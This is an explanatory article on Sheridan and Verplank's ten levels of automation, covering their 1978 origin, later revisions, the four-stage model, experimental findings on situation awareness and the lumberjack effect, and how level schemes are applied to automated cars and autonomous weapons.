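# Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation and their use for AI autonomy

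## What do the ten levels say, and how were they revised?

A level of automation is a step on a scale of how much of a decision or action a machine takes over from a person. The best-known scale has ten steps, ranging from a person working without a computer's help to a computer that decides, acts and need not tell anyone. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank introduced it in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), an MIT review of how people control underwater vehicles from a distance. Engineers have since applied it to aircraft, hospitals, cars and software, mostly in a shorter wording that changes several of the steps.

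The scale belongs to function allocation, a branch of engineering that deals with which parts of a task go to people and which to machines. An older method, the Fitts list, set out what people and machines each do better, and designers assigned each task accordingly. Sheridan and Verplank were among the first to publish the idea that a designer also has to decide how far to automate a task, according to PetroWiki's *Levels of automation*, a reference page for petroleum engineers.

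### The problem under the sea

By the late 1970s human divers were close to their limits. Deeper work meant longer decompression, and the death figures for commercial divers in the North Sea were alarming. A crewed submersible could go deeper, but its pressure hull and life support made it far more expensive than the same craft without a crew. The remaining option was the teleoperator, a vehicle with sensors and mechanical arms or thrusters that a person controls remotely. Its cameras could already see in less light than the human eye, but it couldn't see in murky water, its arms were still slow and clumsy compared with human hands, and the link to the surface added delay and noise.

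The link was worst for untethered vehicles, which until then had mostly followed simple pre-programmed or target-seeking paths. In *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles*, Verplank proposed overlaying a "predictor" display on the slow-scan video or sonar picture. In his simulations, operators using the display steered well under conditions that otherwise made control practically impossible.

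Computers were getting smaller and cheaper, but a robot that could handle a one-off job on the seabed by itself was out of reach. Sheridan and Verplank wrote in their 1978 report that engineers had neither the devices nor "the understanding to build such devices" (quoted in Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, 2011). Breakdowns at sea were also expensive, so there was reason to design conservatively. Sheridan and Verplank proposed adding a modest amount of computing to the teleoperator and leaving planning and the higher decisions to the person. They expected better computers to eliminate some human functions and increase the demands on the others.

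In what Sheridan and Verplank called supervisory control, a machine has its own sensors, motors and computer, and can make decisions for short periods under restricted conditions. A person watches from a distance and occasionally reprograms the machine or takes over. They distinguished sharing control from trading it. When a person and a computer share control, they work on the same task at the same time, and the computer either makes the person's work easier or lets the person do more than they could alone. When they trade control, one hands the whole task to the other. The computer may do the task while the person stands by, replace the person altogether, or serve as a backup in case the person fails.

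T. L. Brooks, working on a thesis in the same laboratory, was building a system of this kind called SUPERMAN. In his example of taking a nut off a bolt, the operator guided the arm to the nut, had it grip, turned the gripper through 180 degrees, and then entered a test in which the arm pulled outward. If the arm met more than a set force, the nut was still on, so the arm let go, went back and turned it again. A further sequence dropped the nut in a box. The operator could save both sequences under one button and run the whole job with a single press. Pulling on the control stick returned the arm to manual control at once, and a stop button froze it. *Human control of AI systems*, a much later paper on oversight, divides the supervisor's work into five steps that fit this case well: planning the task, teaching the computer the plan, monitoring, intervening, and learning from experience for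 next time.

### One decision, ten ways to divide it

Suppose a remotely controlled vehicle is surveying a wreck when a loose cable wraps round its frame. It could reverse out, pull harder, wait for a second vehicle, or cut the cable. Cutting would free it, but the cable may carry power to instruments on the seabed. The table lists the levels in the wording most people now use and applies each one to this decision.

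| Level | What the computer does | The snagged cable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The operator thinks of the possible moves, picks one and works the cutter by remote control. |
| 2 | Offers the full set of options | The screen lists all four moves. The operator picks and acts. |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen lists two: wait, or cut. |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen recommends cutting. The operator may ignore it, and still has to work the cutter. |
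| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The vehicle cuts once the operator presses "approve". |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The vehicle announces that it will cut in thirty seconds, and cuts unless the operator stops it. |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The vehicle cuts and reports the cut. |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The vehicle cuts. The operator finds out by asking. |
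| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The vehicle cuts, and reports it only if its program classes the event as worth reporting. |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | The vehicle deals with the cable and takes no account of the operator. |

At level 2, the computer takes over finding the options. It takes over the choice more gradually, narrowing the options at level 3 and recommending one at level 4. The operator still carries out the action at these levels. Level 5 is the first at which the computer carries it out, and it needs the operator's approval to do so.

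Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when the operator doesn't respond. If the operator has left the desk, a level 5 vehicle stays snagged, while a level 6 vehicle cuts after thirty seconds. Those thirty seconds are the veto window, the limited time in which a person can stop an action before the machine carries it out. How much control the window leaves the operator depends on conditions the level doesn't specify. Thirty seconds may be ample with a clear live picture but of very little use over a slow link, where the picture is already old when it arrives and the stop command takes time to get back.

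From level 7 upward, nobody on the surface can prevent the cut. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in when the computer reports it to the operator, which still matters a good deal to the cable's owner. At level 7 the computer always reports the cut, so the operator can call the owner within a minute. At level 8 it reports only if asked, so the operator has to suspect something first. At level 9 it reports only if the cut meets criteria that someone wrote into the program beforehand.

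The scale also applies to only one decision at a time. The same vehicle might hold its depth at level 7 and respond to cables at level 5, and averaging the two levels would not make sense.

### The table of 1978

The list usually quoted is a later, shorter version of Table 8.2 in Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report. Kitchen Soap's *A Mature Role for Automation*, a blog essay for people who run large websites, for example, cites the table but prints the later wording. The original, as Johnson and colleagues describe it, was three pages long, and its title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". Each level had a description, a column for what the human does and a column for what the computer does, with arrows showing which act leads to which. The entries in these columns came from a small set of functions: requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting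 it, and telling the other party. A footnote allowed for further variations. The shorter version keeps only the descriptions, and nearly every line has the computer as its subject, so it leaves out the human's side of the exchange.

The wording of the levels also changed. At level 1 in the 1978 version, the human did everything up to handing the decision to a computer, which then carried it out. In the cable example, the operator would decide to cut and the computer would move the cutter. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) still describes level 1 this way. In the later version, level 1 involves no computer help at all.

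In the original 1978 version, the computer suggests a single option as early as level 3, and at level 4 it selects the action, which the human may or may not perform. Only the later version has the computer narrow the options to a few. At level 6, the original computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it". The later version allows "a restricted time to veto", a weaker requirement that a designer could claim to meet by giving the operator two seconds.

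The top step changed as well. In 1978 the level 10 computer did the job if it judged that the job should be done, and told the human if it judged that the human should know. Level 10 therefore added to level 9 the power to decide whether to act at all. The vehicle, for example, would decide for itself whether a snagged cable was a problem. The later phrase, "ignoring the human", is blunter and less clear about what the machine has gained. Mixed versions also circulate. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* uses the later wording for the bottom step and something close to the original for the top. "Level 1" or "level 10" can therefore mean more than one thing in a technical paper that doesn't quote the wording, and it is worth checking which list the paper uses.

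Sheridan himself later remarked that people had taken the published descriptions "more seriously than were expected".

### Four stages, each with its own level

The version that became standard appeared in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. Its main novelty was something other than the rewording. The ten steps deal with choosing an action and carrying it out, and a great deal of what computers do for people happens earlier, when they gather data and make sense of it. The three researchers therefore split a task into four stages, modelled on a simple account of how people process information:

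- **Information acquisition:** sensing and registering data. At a low level the system might point a sensor where the operator wants it. At a higher one it highlights the important items, and higher still it filters out the rest, so that the operator never sees them.
- **Information analysis:** drawing inferences from the data. Verplank's predictor display is a modest case, since it works out where the vehicle is heading and leaves the steering to the person.
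- **Decision and action selection:** choosing among alternatives.
- **Action implementation:** carrying out the choice.

Each stage can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system has four levels rather than one. On a hospital ward, for example, a bedside monitor might collect a patient's vital signs and raise an alert without human help, which is a high level of acquisition. Diagnostic software ranks three likely causes and leaves the doctor to weigh them, which is a middling level of analysis. A treatment adviser recommends a dose, which is level 4 on the decision scale. After the doctor has chosen the dose, an infusion pump delivers the drug by itself for eight hours, which is a high level of implementation. Giving the whole system a single level, such as 6, would hide the fact that the doctor still chooses the dose while monitoring and delivery are automatic.

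The readings are more exact for some stages than for others. The ten-step list is a scale for decision and action selection, and Gawron (2019) reproduces it under that heading in *Automation in Aviation*, a review for the research organisation MITRE. For the other stages, the model has a continuum from low to high with examples along it. One can say that a new monitor automates acquisition more than the old one did, but there is no agreed unit for comparing how much it automates acquisition with how much the pump automates action.

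Parasuraman and colleagues meant the model as a design tool. A designer first identifies which stages a proposed system would automate and picks a tentative level for each. The designer then considers how that choice would affect people's workload, skills, readiness to check the machine, and situation awareness (their grasp of what the system is doing, what that means and what will happen next). The researchers put this test first because, in their view, automation changes what people do and can give them new coordination work. In a second round of tests, the designer considers the automation's reliability and the consequences of its errors, then adjusts the levels as needed.

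A hospital might consider moving the treatment adviser from level 4 to level 6, so that a dose goes ahead unless a nurse objects within a minute. The first test is whether busy nurses would really look at each dose or let the minute run out. Even if a trial shows that they do look, the designer still has to consider, for the second test, how often the adviser is wrong and what a wrong dose does to a patient. For some drugs, the designer would then return to level 4. The procedure is only as good as the evidence on human performance used in the first test, which experimenters have spent decades trying to supply.

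The three researchers made specific recommendations for air traffic control. Designers could automate information acquisition and analysis to a high level if the system proved reliable, but could automate decisions to a high level only where the risk was low. For all other decisions, the computer should go no further than suggesting a preferred option, which is level 4. For example, if an aircraft has to leave its path to avoid severe turbulence or another aircraft, the computer may offer the controller alternatives but should not choose one by itself. If designers did automate a risky decision beyond level 4, they should keep a human involved in carrying it out, so that someone has a last chance to catch a mistake.

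The paper gives this advice firmly, but it also states that the model does not prescribe what should and should not be automated. These are consistent if the model organises the question and the advice comes from evidence and judgement about one field. Sheridan has maintained this position. Canellas and Haga (2020), who criticise the use of levels for automated cars, cite his 2018 explanation that levels of automation were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation".

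Some ordinary cases are hard to classify even with four stages. Kitchen Soap describes how the online marketplace Etsy handled certain server faults. Engineers decided in advance what the repair should be and how to do it, and a monitoring program determined when to run it. The computer acts alone at the moment of repair, which looks like level 7 or higher, but humans chose the action, perhaps months before. The ten levels describe only the moment of decision, so they leave out this earlier choice, which supervisory control includes in the step of teaching the machine.

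### Rival scales

Other researchers kept the idea of levels but based them on different things. In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris used five levels, which Gawron lists as no automation, decision support, "consensual" artificial intelligence (the system acts if the person concurs), "monitored" artificial intelligence (the person can only veto) and full automation. They graded only the person's active part in the task, not whether the person is told about an action afterwards, so Sheridan and Verplank's last four levels become one.

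Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, also defined ten levels, built from four functions: monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. A person, a computer or both together could perform each function, and Endsley and Kaber named ten of the 81 possible combinations. Their scale added monitoring, and it also added joint work on a single function, which Sheridan and Verplank had described as sharing control but left out of their own scale. The original level 1, where a human decides and a computer executes, is Endsley and Kaber's third level, "batch processing".

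Charles Billings wrote a scale for pilots that runs from direct manual control through assisted and shared control to management by delegation, by consent and by exception, and ends in autonomous operation. It covers help with continuous flying and standing orders such as telling the autopilot to hold an altitude, neither of which is a single decision. Billings also held that automation should never "perform or fail silently" (PetroWiki), so a cockpit built to that rule could not use levels 8, 9 or 10.

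## Do levels of automation predict how well people perform?

Parasuraman and colleagues advised designers to judge a proposed level of automation by its effects on the people working with it. This advice helps only if those effects are predictable. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have run experiments to test whether they are, mostly by looking for a few well-known problems that arise when people supervise a machine.

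People using automated systems can lose situation awareness. For example, a pilot whose autopilot has held the altitude for an hour may not know how high the aircraft is. To measure awareness, experimenters often freeze a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask the participant what was on them.

Complacency is checking reliable automation too little. An operator who has watched a monitoring system catch every fault for months stops looking at the gauges. This saves effort on most days but does harm when the system misses a fault. Automation bias is the habit of following a machine's advice despite contrary evidence. A nurse makes an error of commission by giving ten times the usual dose because an automated treatment adviser recommended it, even though the patient's chart is in plain view. The nurse makes an error of omission by overlooking a falling pulse because no alarm sounded.

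A higher degree of automation (a higher level, a later stage, or both) is expected to improve performance and reduce workload while the machine works, but make performance worse when it fails. Christopher Wickens named this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. The supposed mechanism is that when the machine takes over some of the work, the person attends to something else, and so knows less about the process when they have to take the work back.

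### What the experiments found

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber had thirty people run a simulated control task at various levels of automation, with several automation failures. Performance improved most when the computer carried out the actions, but only during normal operation. After a failure, people recovered worse if the computer had been carrying out the actions for them. Automating the choice between options lowered workload and raised situation awareness but barely improved performance. Performance was worse when person and computer generated the options jointly than when either did so alone, which is a problem for any scale that treats each addition of computer help as a higher level.

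Single experiments like this one gave conflicting results, and most were small. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues therefore pooled 18 of them in a meta-analysis. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The team ranked manual control 0 and the other conditions upward from 1, counting both a higher level within a stage and a later stage as more automation. They had no common unit across stages, so they could not have ranked a system that analyses a great deal but chooses nothing against one that analyses little but makes some choices. None of the 18 experiments made that comparison. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later defended the meta-analysis in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020).

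They also ranked the results. Two conditions got different ranks if the original experimenters had found a statistically significant difference between them, and tied ranks if not. The team chose this crude method because few of the papers reported effect sizes.

Kendall's tau then measures how well the two rankings agree, from 1 (every pair of conditions in the same order) to −1 (every pair reversed). Suppose an experiment compares three degrees of automation, and people perform significantly better with the third than with the other two, which don't differ. The automation ranks are 1, 2 and 3, and the performance ranks are 1.5, 1.5 and 3. Of the three possible pairs, two agree in order, none disagree, and one ties on performance. Tau divides agreements minus disagreements by the square root of the number of untied pairs in one ranking times the number in the other:

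τ = (2 − 0) / √(3 × 2) = 0.816

That figure appears four times in the paper's table, with either a plus or a minus sign. It doesn't measure the size of an effect, so a gain of half a second and a gain of half a minute produce the same tau if both are significant.

The team averaged the taus for each outcome and tested whether each average differed from zero in the predicted direction. The p-value is the chance of getting an average at least that far from zero in that direction if automation made no difference.

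| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | One-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | .509 | .0005 |
| Performance after return to manual control | 9 | −.337 | .03 |
| Subjective workload | 12 | −.242 | about .11 (printed as .056) |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | .05 |

Higher levels of automation reliably improve routine performance. They also worsen performance after the automation fails, though this effect is weaker, with a negative tau in five of the nine experiments.

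The workload result is not significant, and its reported p-value doesn't match its test statistic. A t of −1.284 from twelve experiments gives a p of about .11, twice what the paper reports. Six of the experiments found that workload fell with more automation, four found no relation, and two found that it rose steeply. Vasta and Biondi (2025) also describe the findings on partly automated driving as mixed in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*.

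The result for situation awareness is right at the conventional threshold, and there is some doubt about what it measures. The team combined direct tests of what people knew with indirect signs such as errors of omission and commission. A person who knows what the system is doing can still make such an error, for instance through misplaced trust, so part of this evidence is about behaviour rather than awareness.

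The team claims that the harm begins when automation goes from helping people analyse information to helping them select an action. Six of the experiments compared conditions across this boundary. Among these, the average tau was .68 for routine performance and −.90 for return to manual control, a far steeper trade-off than in the full set. The team proposes that people lose track of the situation when they are given a choice of action instead of making it themselves. If so, designers should worry more about introducing recommendations, such as when to turn a vehicle, than about improving the display of where it is heading.

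The −.90 figure is uncertain, though, because the table has return-to-manual scores for only two of the six experiments (−.816 and −1), and Onnasch and Manzey, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, worked on both. The boundary is a good hypothesis, but the evidence for it is thin. It agrees with the advice of Parasuraman and colleagues for air traffic control, which was to automate analysis freely and risky decisions hardly at all. The meta-analysis team rejected the popular view that medium levels are best, because they found no degree of automation below which the benefits came without drawbacks.

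A more recent experiment in simulated air traffic control suggests that automation on the safe side of the boundary can also harm performance. In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025), participants had a higher-degree aid and a lower-degree one that highlighted aircraft. Reliable highlighting could help them when the higher-degree aid failed, but if the highlighting failed too, they were worse at detecting the failure, apparently because they had relied on it to know where to look. Predicting this result requires knowing which aids a person uses to check the others, as well as the degree of automation.

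### Do the results hold for experts?

Most of the people in these experiments were students. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study operators in nuclear control-room simulators, made this their main objection in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018). They point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else, and that those four show no consistent pattern. For routine performance, the taus were −.816 for military personnel working outside their expertise, 0 for active-duty personnel in a futuristic scenario, 0 for air traffic controllers and 1 for airline pilots. They accept that levels may predict performance in simple work, but see little reason to extend the prediction to complex work.

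Their point about the missing experts is fair, and Wickens and his co-authors later conceded it. The inconsistent pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because the meta-analysis counts any difference that isn't statistically significant as a tie. A small experiment will therefore tend to score zero whether or not automation had an effect. The experiment with active-duty personnel had three participants at each level, so a zero there is little evidence that automation had no effect.

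Jamieson and Skraaning had better evidence of their own. In a 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling: Four Studies on the Road to Disillusionment*, they listed simulator experiments going back to 1997. They then tested the lumberjack effect directly in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Eight licensed crews worked through realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator, using a computerised procedure system with a manual setting and three increasing degrees of automation. When a relief valve failed to close, more automation did not make the crews worse at handling the fault. It also did not change their workload, and it increased their situation awareness, which the lumberjack effect predicts should fall.

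Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. Their most serious complaint is that the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the automation breaks down or gives bad advice, whereas here a valve broke and the procedure system kept working. A good procedure system that keeps working ought to help people deal with a broken valve. Jamieson and Skraaning's own 2018 paper gives this reading some support. In one table, they entered the performance result of what appears to be the same experiment under routine performance and left the column for return to manual control empty.

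The situation awareness measure is also open to question because it was based on operators' judgments of how important various plant readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Wickens and colleagues added that eight crews may be too few to detect a difference, and that the experiment had no separate measure of routine performance for comparison. They also pointed out that operators had reported more trouble staying in the loop at higher degrees of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning had disregarded those ratings because performance didn't change.

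The two sides did not reach agreement. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each point and kept their sceptical conclusion. They returned to the broken valve in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), where they argued that researchers define failure too narrowly or too broadly. They illustrated this with aviation incidents, including the 2009 crash of a Turkish Airlines flight near Amsterdam. A faulty altimeter indicated that the aircraft was almost on the ground, so the automatic throttle cut the power, as its designers had intended at that height. The throttle hadn't broken in the ordinary sense, but pilots would hardly say that the automation had worked.

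That is a good argument against testing only sudden, unexplained breakdowns, but it doesn't fully defend the nuclear experiment, because the procedure system there was not acting on false information either. The experiment shows that crews using highly automated procedures coped no worse with a fault in the plant. How they would cope with a wrong procedure is still unknown. Wickens and colleagues call the wider question open, and point out that aviation accident reports often list lost awareness as a cause. These reports show that experts do lose track of automated systems, but not whether this happens more often at higher levels of automation, because nobody counts the uneventful flights.

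Task type may explain part of the disagreement. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found that task type was the factor most strongly associated with situation awareness, out of seven examined, and that awareness was only moderately associated with performance. Working through a checklist with colleagues, with no competing job, is very different from tracking several moving targets alone.

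### Is the idea of a level at fault?

Perhaps the levels predict performance poorly because the concept behind them is flawed. Sidney Dekker and David Woods argued something close to this in their 2002 paper "MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?". MABA-MABA, short for "men are better at, machines are better at", is a nickname for the Fitts list. They objected that such lists treat work as a fixed quantity that a designer can hand over piece by piece. A new machine also creates work, such as setting it up, watching it and working out why it did something odd. Dividing the work on a finer scale relies on the same mistaken assumption.

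Parasuraman and colleagues had allowed for this with their first test, so the objection applies mainly to designers who simply pick a level from the list. It is still a problem for the theory, because if moving from level 4 to level 6 changes the job itself, and changes it differently in a cockpit and on a hospital ward, level 6 may have no general effect.

Woods returned to the subject as one of the four authors of an essay on military and space systems. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), reject these beliefs:

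1. Autonomy is a single dimension.
2. Levels of autonomy are a sound scientific basis for planning development.
3. Autonomy is a component that one can build into a machine.
4. Some systems are autonomous without qualification.
5. Full autonomy removes the need for people and machines to work together.
6. Machines simply replace or multiply human ability.
7. Full autonomy is possible and always desirable.

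The strongest objection to levels is that they put autonomy on a single dimension. Bradshaw and colleagues separate self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to manage without help, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers could do a good deal for themselves, but mission managers feared an expensive mistake and had a large team of engineers direct them closely. A single number can't distinguish this case from the more dangerous opposite, a machine with more freedom than competence.

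The ten levels order what a computer may do with a decision before it involves a person. They were never presented as a measure of competence, and a competent machine and an incompetent one can both operate at level 7. This greatly limits how well the level alone can predict performance, because how often and how badly a machine fails also depends on its competence.

The essay's case against simple replacement is also relevant to the workload results. When a machine makes a job easier, organisations tend to respond by demanding more or faster work. Bradshaw and colleagues call this the law of stretched systems, a phrase from Woods and Erik Hollnagel. An experiment that holds the number of tasks constant will not show this effect. In a real control room, automation might reduce the effort of each task but leave the operator as busy as before, with more to keep track of.

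Practitioners have also had trouble with levels. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a 2013 report to the US Federal Aviation Administration about airlines that had written fixed levels of automation into their cockpit policies. After some experience, several airlines concluded that the policy "assumed a linear hierarchy that does not exist". Pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight management computer on and off independently, and many combinations have no natural order. The airlines changed their rules to let pilots use whatever combination suits the situation. At a 2014 oil-drilling workshop, a chief software architect at Schlumberger asked whether anyone present found levels useful, and nobody said yes.

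Giving each cockpit function its own level, much as the four-stage model does for each stage, would describe the cockpit correctly. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that with enough separate scales, every system becomes a unique case, and the designer again has a description but no prediction. This seems logically right to me.

 The same trade-off between accuracy and generality affects the proposed replacements.

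Johnson and colleagues propose that designers start from interdependence, the ways in which people and machines rely on each other during a task. The designer breaks the task into small steps, lists what each step requires, and asks who could perform it and who could help. In the case of the snagged cable, the vehicle can see the cable, but only the operator has the chart that shows what it powers. The vehicle therefore has to send a usable picture, and the operator has to be able to mark the cable as off limits, whether the design is at level 4 or level 6. This analysis gives an engineer much more to build from than a level does, but it takes longer and the result applies to one system, so it can't replace levels as a way of predicting performance in general.

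The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that more automation need not mean less human control. He puts the two on separate axes and argues that good designs can be high on both. A phone camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure by itself, while the photographer frames the picture, shifts the focus with a tap, decides when to shoot and deletes bad shots.

A defender of levels can reply that the camera makes several decisions, some at a high level and some at level 1, and that control of each one must still fall somewhere between the person and the machine. That works for the cable, which the vehicle either may or may not cut without approval. It works less well for the exposure, which the camera sets without asking and the photographer can change a second later. The ten levels cover whether a person can stop an action beforehand and whether they hear about it afterwards, but not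 whether anyone can undo it.

David Kaber, Endsley's co-author from 1999, defended levels of automation in the position paper that opened the 2018 debate in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. He admitted that the experimental results conflict, and agreed that researchers should study real working conditions and consider teamwork and trust. But he wanted finer-grained models of levels, and was reluctant to abandon the framework before there was a better one. Designers find it useful, and they have to divide the work even if the theory is unfinished. Wickens's work supports a more limited use of levels. A ranking is enough for a designer choosing between two versions of the same system, who only needs to know which one automates more.

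Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that a guide that predicted performance poorly could be useful in safety-critical work, and they thought the lack of a replacement was no reason to keep it. They also looked to the research on levels for help with their own design work on highly automated nuclear plants, but found no guidance. They wanted to know whether a crew should deal with many separate automated agents or with one that communicates for the rest, and whether one operator or the whole crew should handle the exchange.

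## How have levels been used for cars and weapons?

Jamieson and Skraaning report that Kaber pointed to the car industry in defending levels of automation. Engineers there use the J3016 standard to sort driving systems into six levels, numbered 0 to 5. SAE International, an association of engineers, first issued the standard in 2014. The current edition is its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). A revision, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, has been in preparation since August 2023.

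### Who is driving?

The levels concern the dynamic driving task, SAE's term for steering, controlling speed, and watching the road and responding to what happens there. The task does not include choosing the destination or the time of travel. The levels differ in who performs the task, who takes over when something goes wrong, and the conditions under which the system may run, which can include the type of road, the weather, the speed and the time of day.

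| Level | Who performs the driving task | Who takes over | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | The driver | The driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | The driver, while the system either steers or controls speed | The driver | Limited |
| 2, partial | The system steers and controls speed; the driver watches the road and supervises | The driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional | The system | A user who must be ready to take over | Limited |
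| 4, high | The system | The system | Limited |
| 5, full | The system | The system | Wherever a typically skilled person could reasonably drive |

At level 2 the driver is still driving, even when they have nothing to do for minutes at a time. At level 3 the user may stop watching the road but has to respond when the car prompts them. A level 4 car does not need the user to respond. If it reaches the end of the motorway while the user is asleep, it might pull onto the shoulder, switch on its hazard lights and stop. Level 5 removes the limits on where and when the system may run, though the car may still have to wait for a whiteout to pass.

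The level describes the feature in use, so one car can offer level 1 cruise control, level 3 driving in traffic jams and level 4 valet parking.

A single feature can involve decisions at different levels of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Suppose a car at SAE level 2 adjusts its distance from the car ahead without asking, but changes lanes only after the driver approves. The lane change is at level 5 on that scale, and the speed adjustments are at level 7 or above. SAE level 2 covers both, because the driver has to watch the road throughout, but it doesn't specify which decisions need approval. Conversely, a driver who knew only that lane changes need approval wouldn't know whether it was all right to read a book between them.

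SAE International describes its levels as "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that the numbers are labels and a level 4 feature is not better or more advanced than a level 3 one. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at level 4 for decades, while a level 3 car that copes with rain and mixed traffic needs far more capable technology. Each level does give the system more of the driver's role than the one before, but the levels don't rank the difficulty of the driving, which also depends on the conditions.

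A driving feature's level states how its designers intend people to use it, so the manufacturer assigns the level and no set of tests can conclusively verify it. Someone who falls asleep in a level 3 car is still, officially, the user who must be ready to take over. A level 4 prototype remains at level 4 even if a test driver supervises every trip. The levels are therefore useful for assigning duties, but they don't predict whether people will perform them, which is what the experiments on situation awareness and complacency tested.

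### From a German legal study

The driving levels have emphasized duties from the start. Around 2010, a project group at BASt, Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, set out to establish whether German law allowed automated driving, so it needed to know what each kind of system left for the driver to do. In *Legal consequences of an increase in vehicle automation*, Gasser, Arzt and colleagues therefore distinguished driving without assistance, assisted driving, and partial, high and full automation.

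They found that partial automation was compatible with German traffic law, since the driver kept watching the road and could take control. High and full automation were incompatible, because a driver who relied on them completely would breach the legal duty to pay attention. The German original, *Rechtsfolgen zunehmender Fahrzeugautomatisierung* (Gasser, Arzt and colleagues, 2012), also considers who would be liable if the law changed to allow these systems. The manufacturer could then face a claim after any accident, unless another road user had broken the rules or the driver had overridden the system.

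SAE's committee largely adopted the German categories and added level 5. The German category of full automation is close to SAE's level 4, and level 5 removes the remaining limits on the conditions in which a car can drive itself. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, published its own levels in 2013. An industry research project compared the three schemes in *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety Final Report* and found that SAE's best matched its criteria.

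SAE's reference list does not include Sheridan and Verplank, and the bibliography of the German report's technical part has only one entry, a dissertation on a steering assistant. The driving levels and the ten-step scale both divide work between a person and a machine by degrees. However, the documented source of the driving levels is the legal study, so calling them a version of the 1978 scale would go too far.

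### The handover at level 3

A level 3 system must ask the user to take over when it is about to reach the limits of its permitted conditions or detects a fault of its own. SAE International requires the request to come early enough for the user to respond, but doesn't specify a number of seconds. At 120 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 330 metres in ten seconds. In that time the user might have to put down a phone, work out what the surrounding traffic is doing and start steering. If the lumberjack effect holds here, the user will be less prepared to take over the better the system has been driving.

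SAE expects the user to notice an obvious mechanical failure, such as a broken suspension component, even if the automated system isn't monitoring for it and makes no request to take over. Even a user absorbed in a film is supposed to feel that something is wrong with the car and act on it.

Failing to respond to a handover request also has the opposite effect from failing to respond during a veto window. At level 6 on the ten-step scale, the machine goes ahead with its plan if the person doesn't respond. A level 3 driving system asks the person to take over and switches itself off after an appropriate time, so if the person doesn't respond, there may be nobody driving. The manufacturer can add a procedure that stops the car in its lane, but SAE treats this as a safety measure outside the levels.

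Some level 3 cars may be able to reach a safe stop on their own in most situations, for example wherever there is a clear shoulder. They remain at level 3 because they sometimes need the user, and SAE doesn't allow a level 3.5. Two cars at the same level can therefore behave very differently when their users are asleep. In *A Critique of the SAE Conditional Driving Automation Definition*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2018) argue that the definition of level 3 is incomplete and that SAE's list lacks at least one important level.

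SAE's strict boundary is useful in law because a user either has to be ready to take over or doesn't. To assess safety, though, a buyer or regulator also needs a separate description of what the car does when the user fails to respond.

### The emergency brake

Another criticism, from Jamieson and Skraaning, is that the 2016 edition of the levels leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, although both intervene in speed or steering, which are part of the driving task. They doubted that such a simplified scheme could provide a good basis for design specifications and regulation. The 2021 edition also leaves out both systems.

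SAE leaves these systems out of its levels because they intervene only for a moment. When a car brakes hard for a child in the road, the driver is still responsible for driving before and afterwards. From level 3 upward, the system does all the driving, including avoiding crashes, so the levels cover crash avoidance there.

That is consistent, but it looks odd beside Sheridan and Verplank's scale. A car whose only automation is emergency braking is at level 0 under SAE's standard. The decision to brake, however, is at level 7 or above on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because the computer acts without asking and the driver finds out only when the car brakes. A regulator who looked only at the driving level would therefore miss one of the most consequential decisions a machine can make on the road without permission.

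### In, on or out of the loop

People who debate autonomous weapons mostly use three terms instead of numbered levels. Human Rights Watch set them out in a 2012 report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. With a human in the loop, a weapon attacks only on a person's command. With a human on the loop, it can select and attack targets by itself while a person watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it selects and attacks targets without any human input.

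"In the loop" corresponds to level 5 on the ten-step scale, where the machine acts only if a person approves, and to the levels below it, where a person carries out the attack. "On the loop" corresponds to level 6, where a person can veto the machine's action. "Out of the loop" covers level 7 and above.

The match is imperfect because a weapon can fire more than once. If it reports each shot, as at level 7, an operator with an off switch can't prevent the first mistake but may be able to prevent the second. If it reports only when asked, the operator may let it repeat the mistake. Both weapons could be called "on the loop", since a person can stop either one, but the operator's practical control over them is very different. Human Rights Watch recognised part of this problem when it counted a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was so limited that the human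 was effectively out of the loop.

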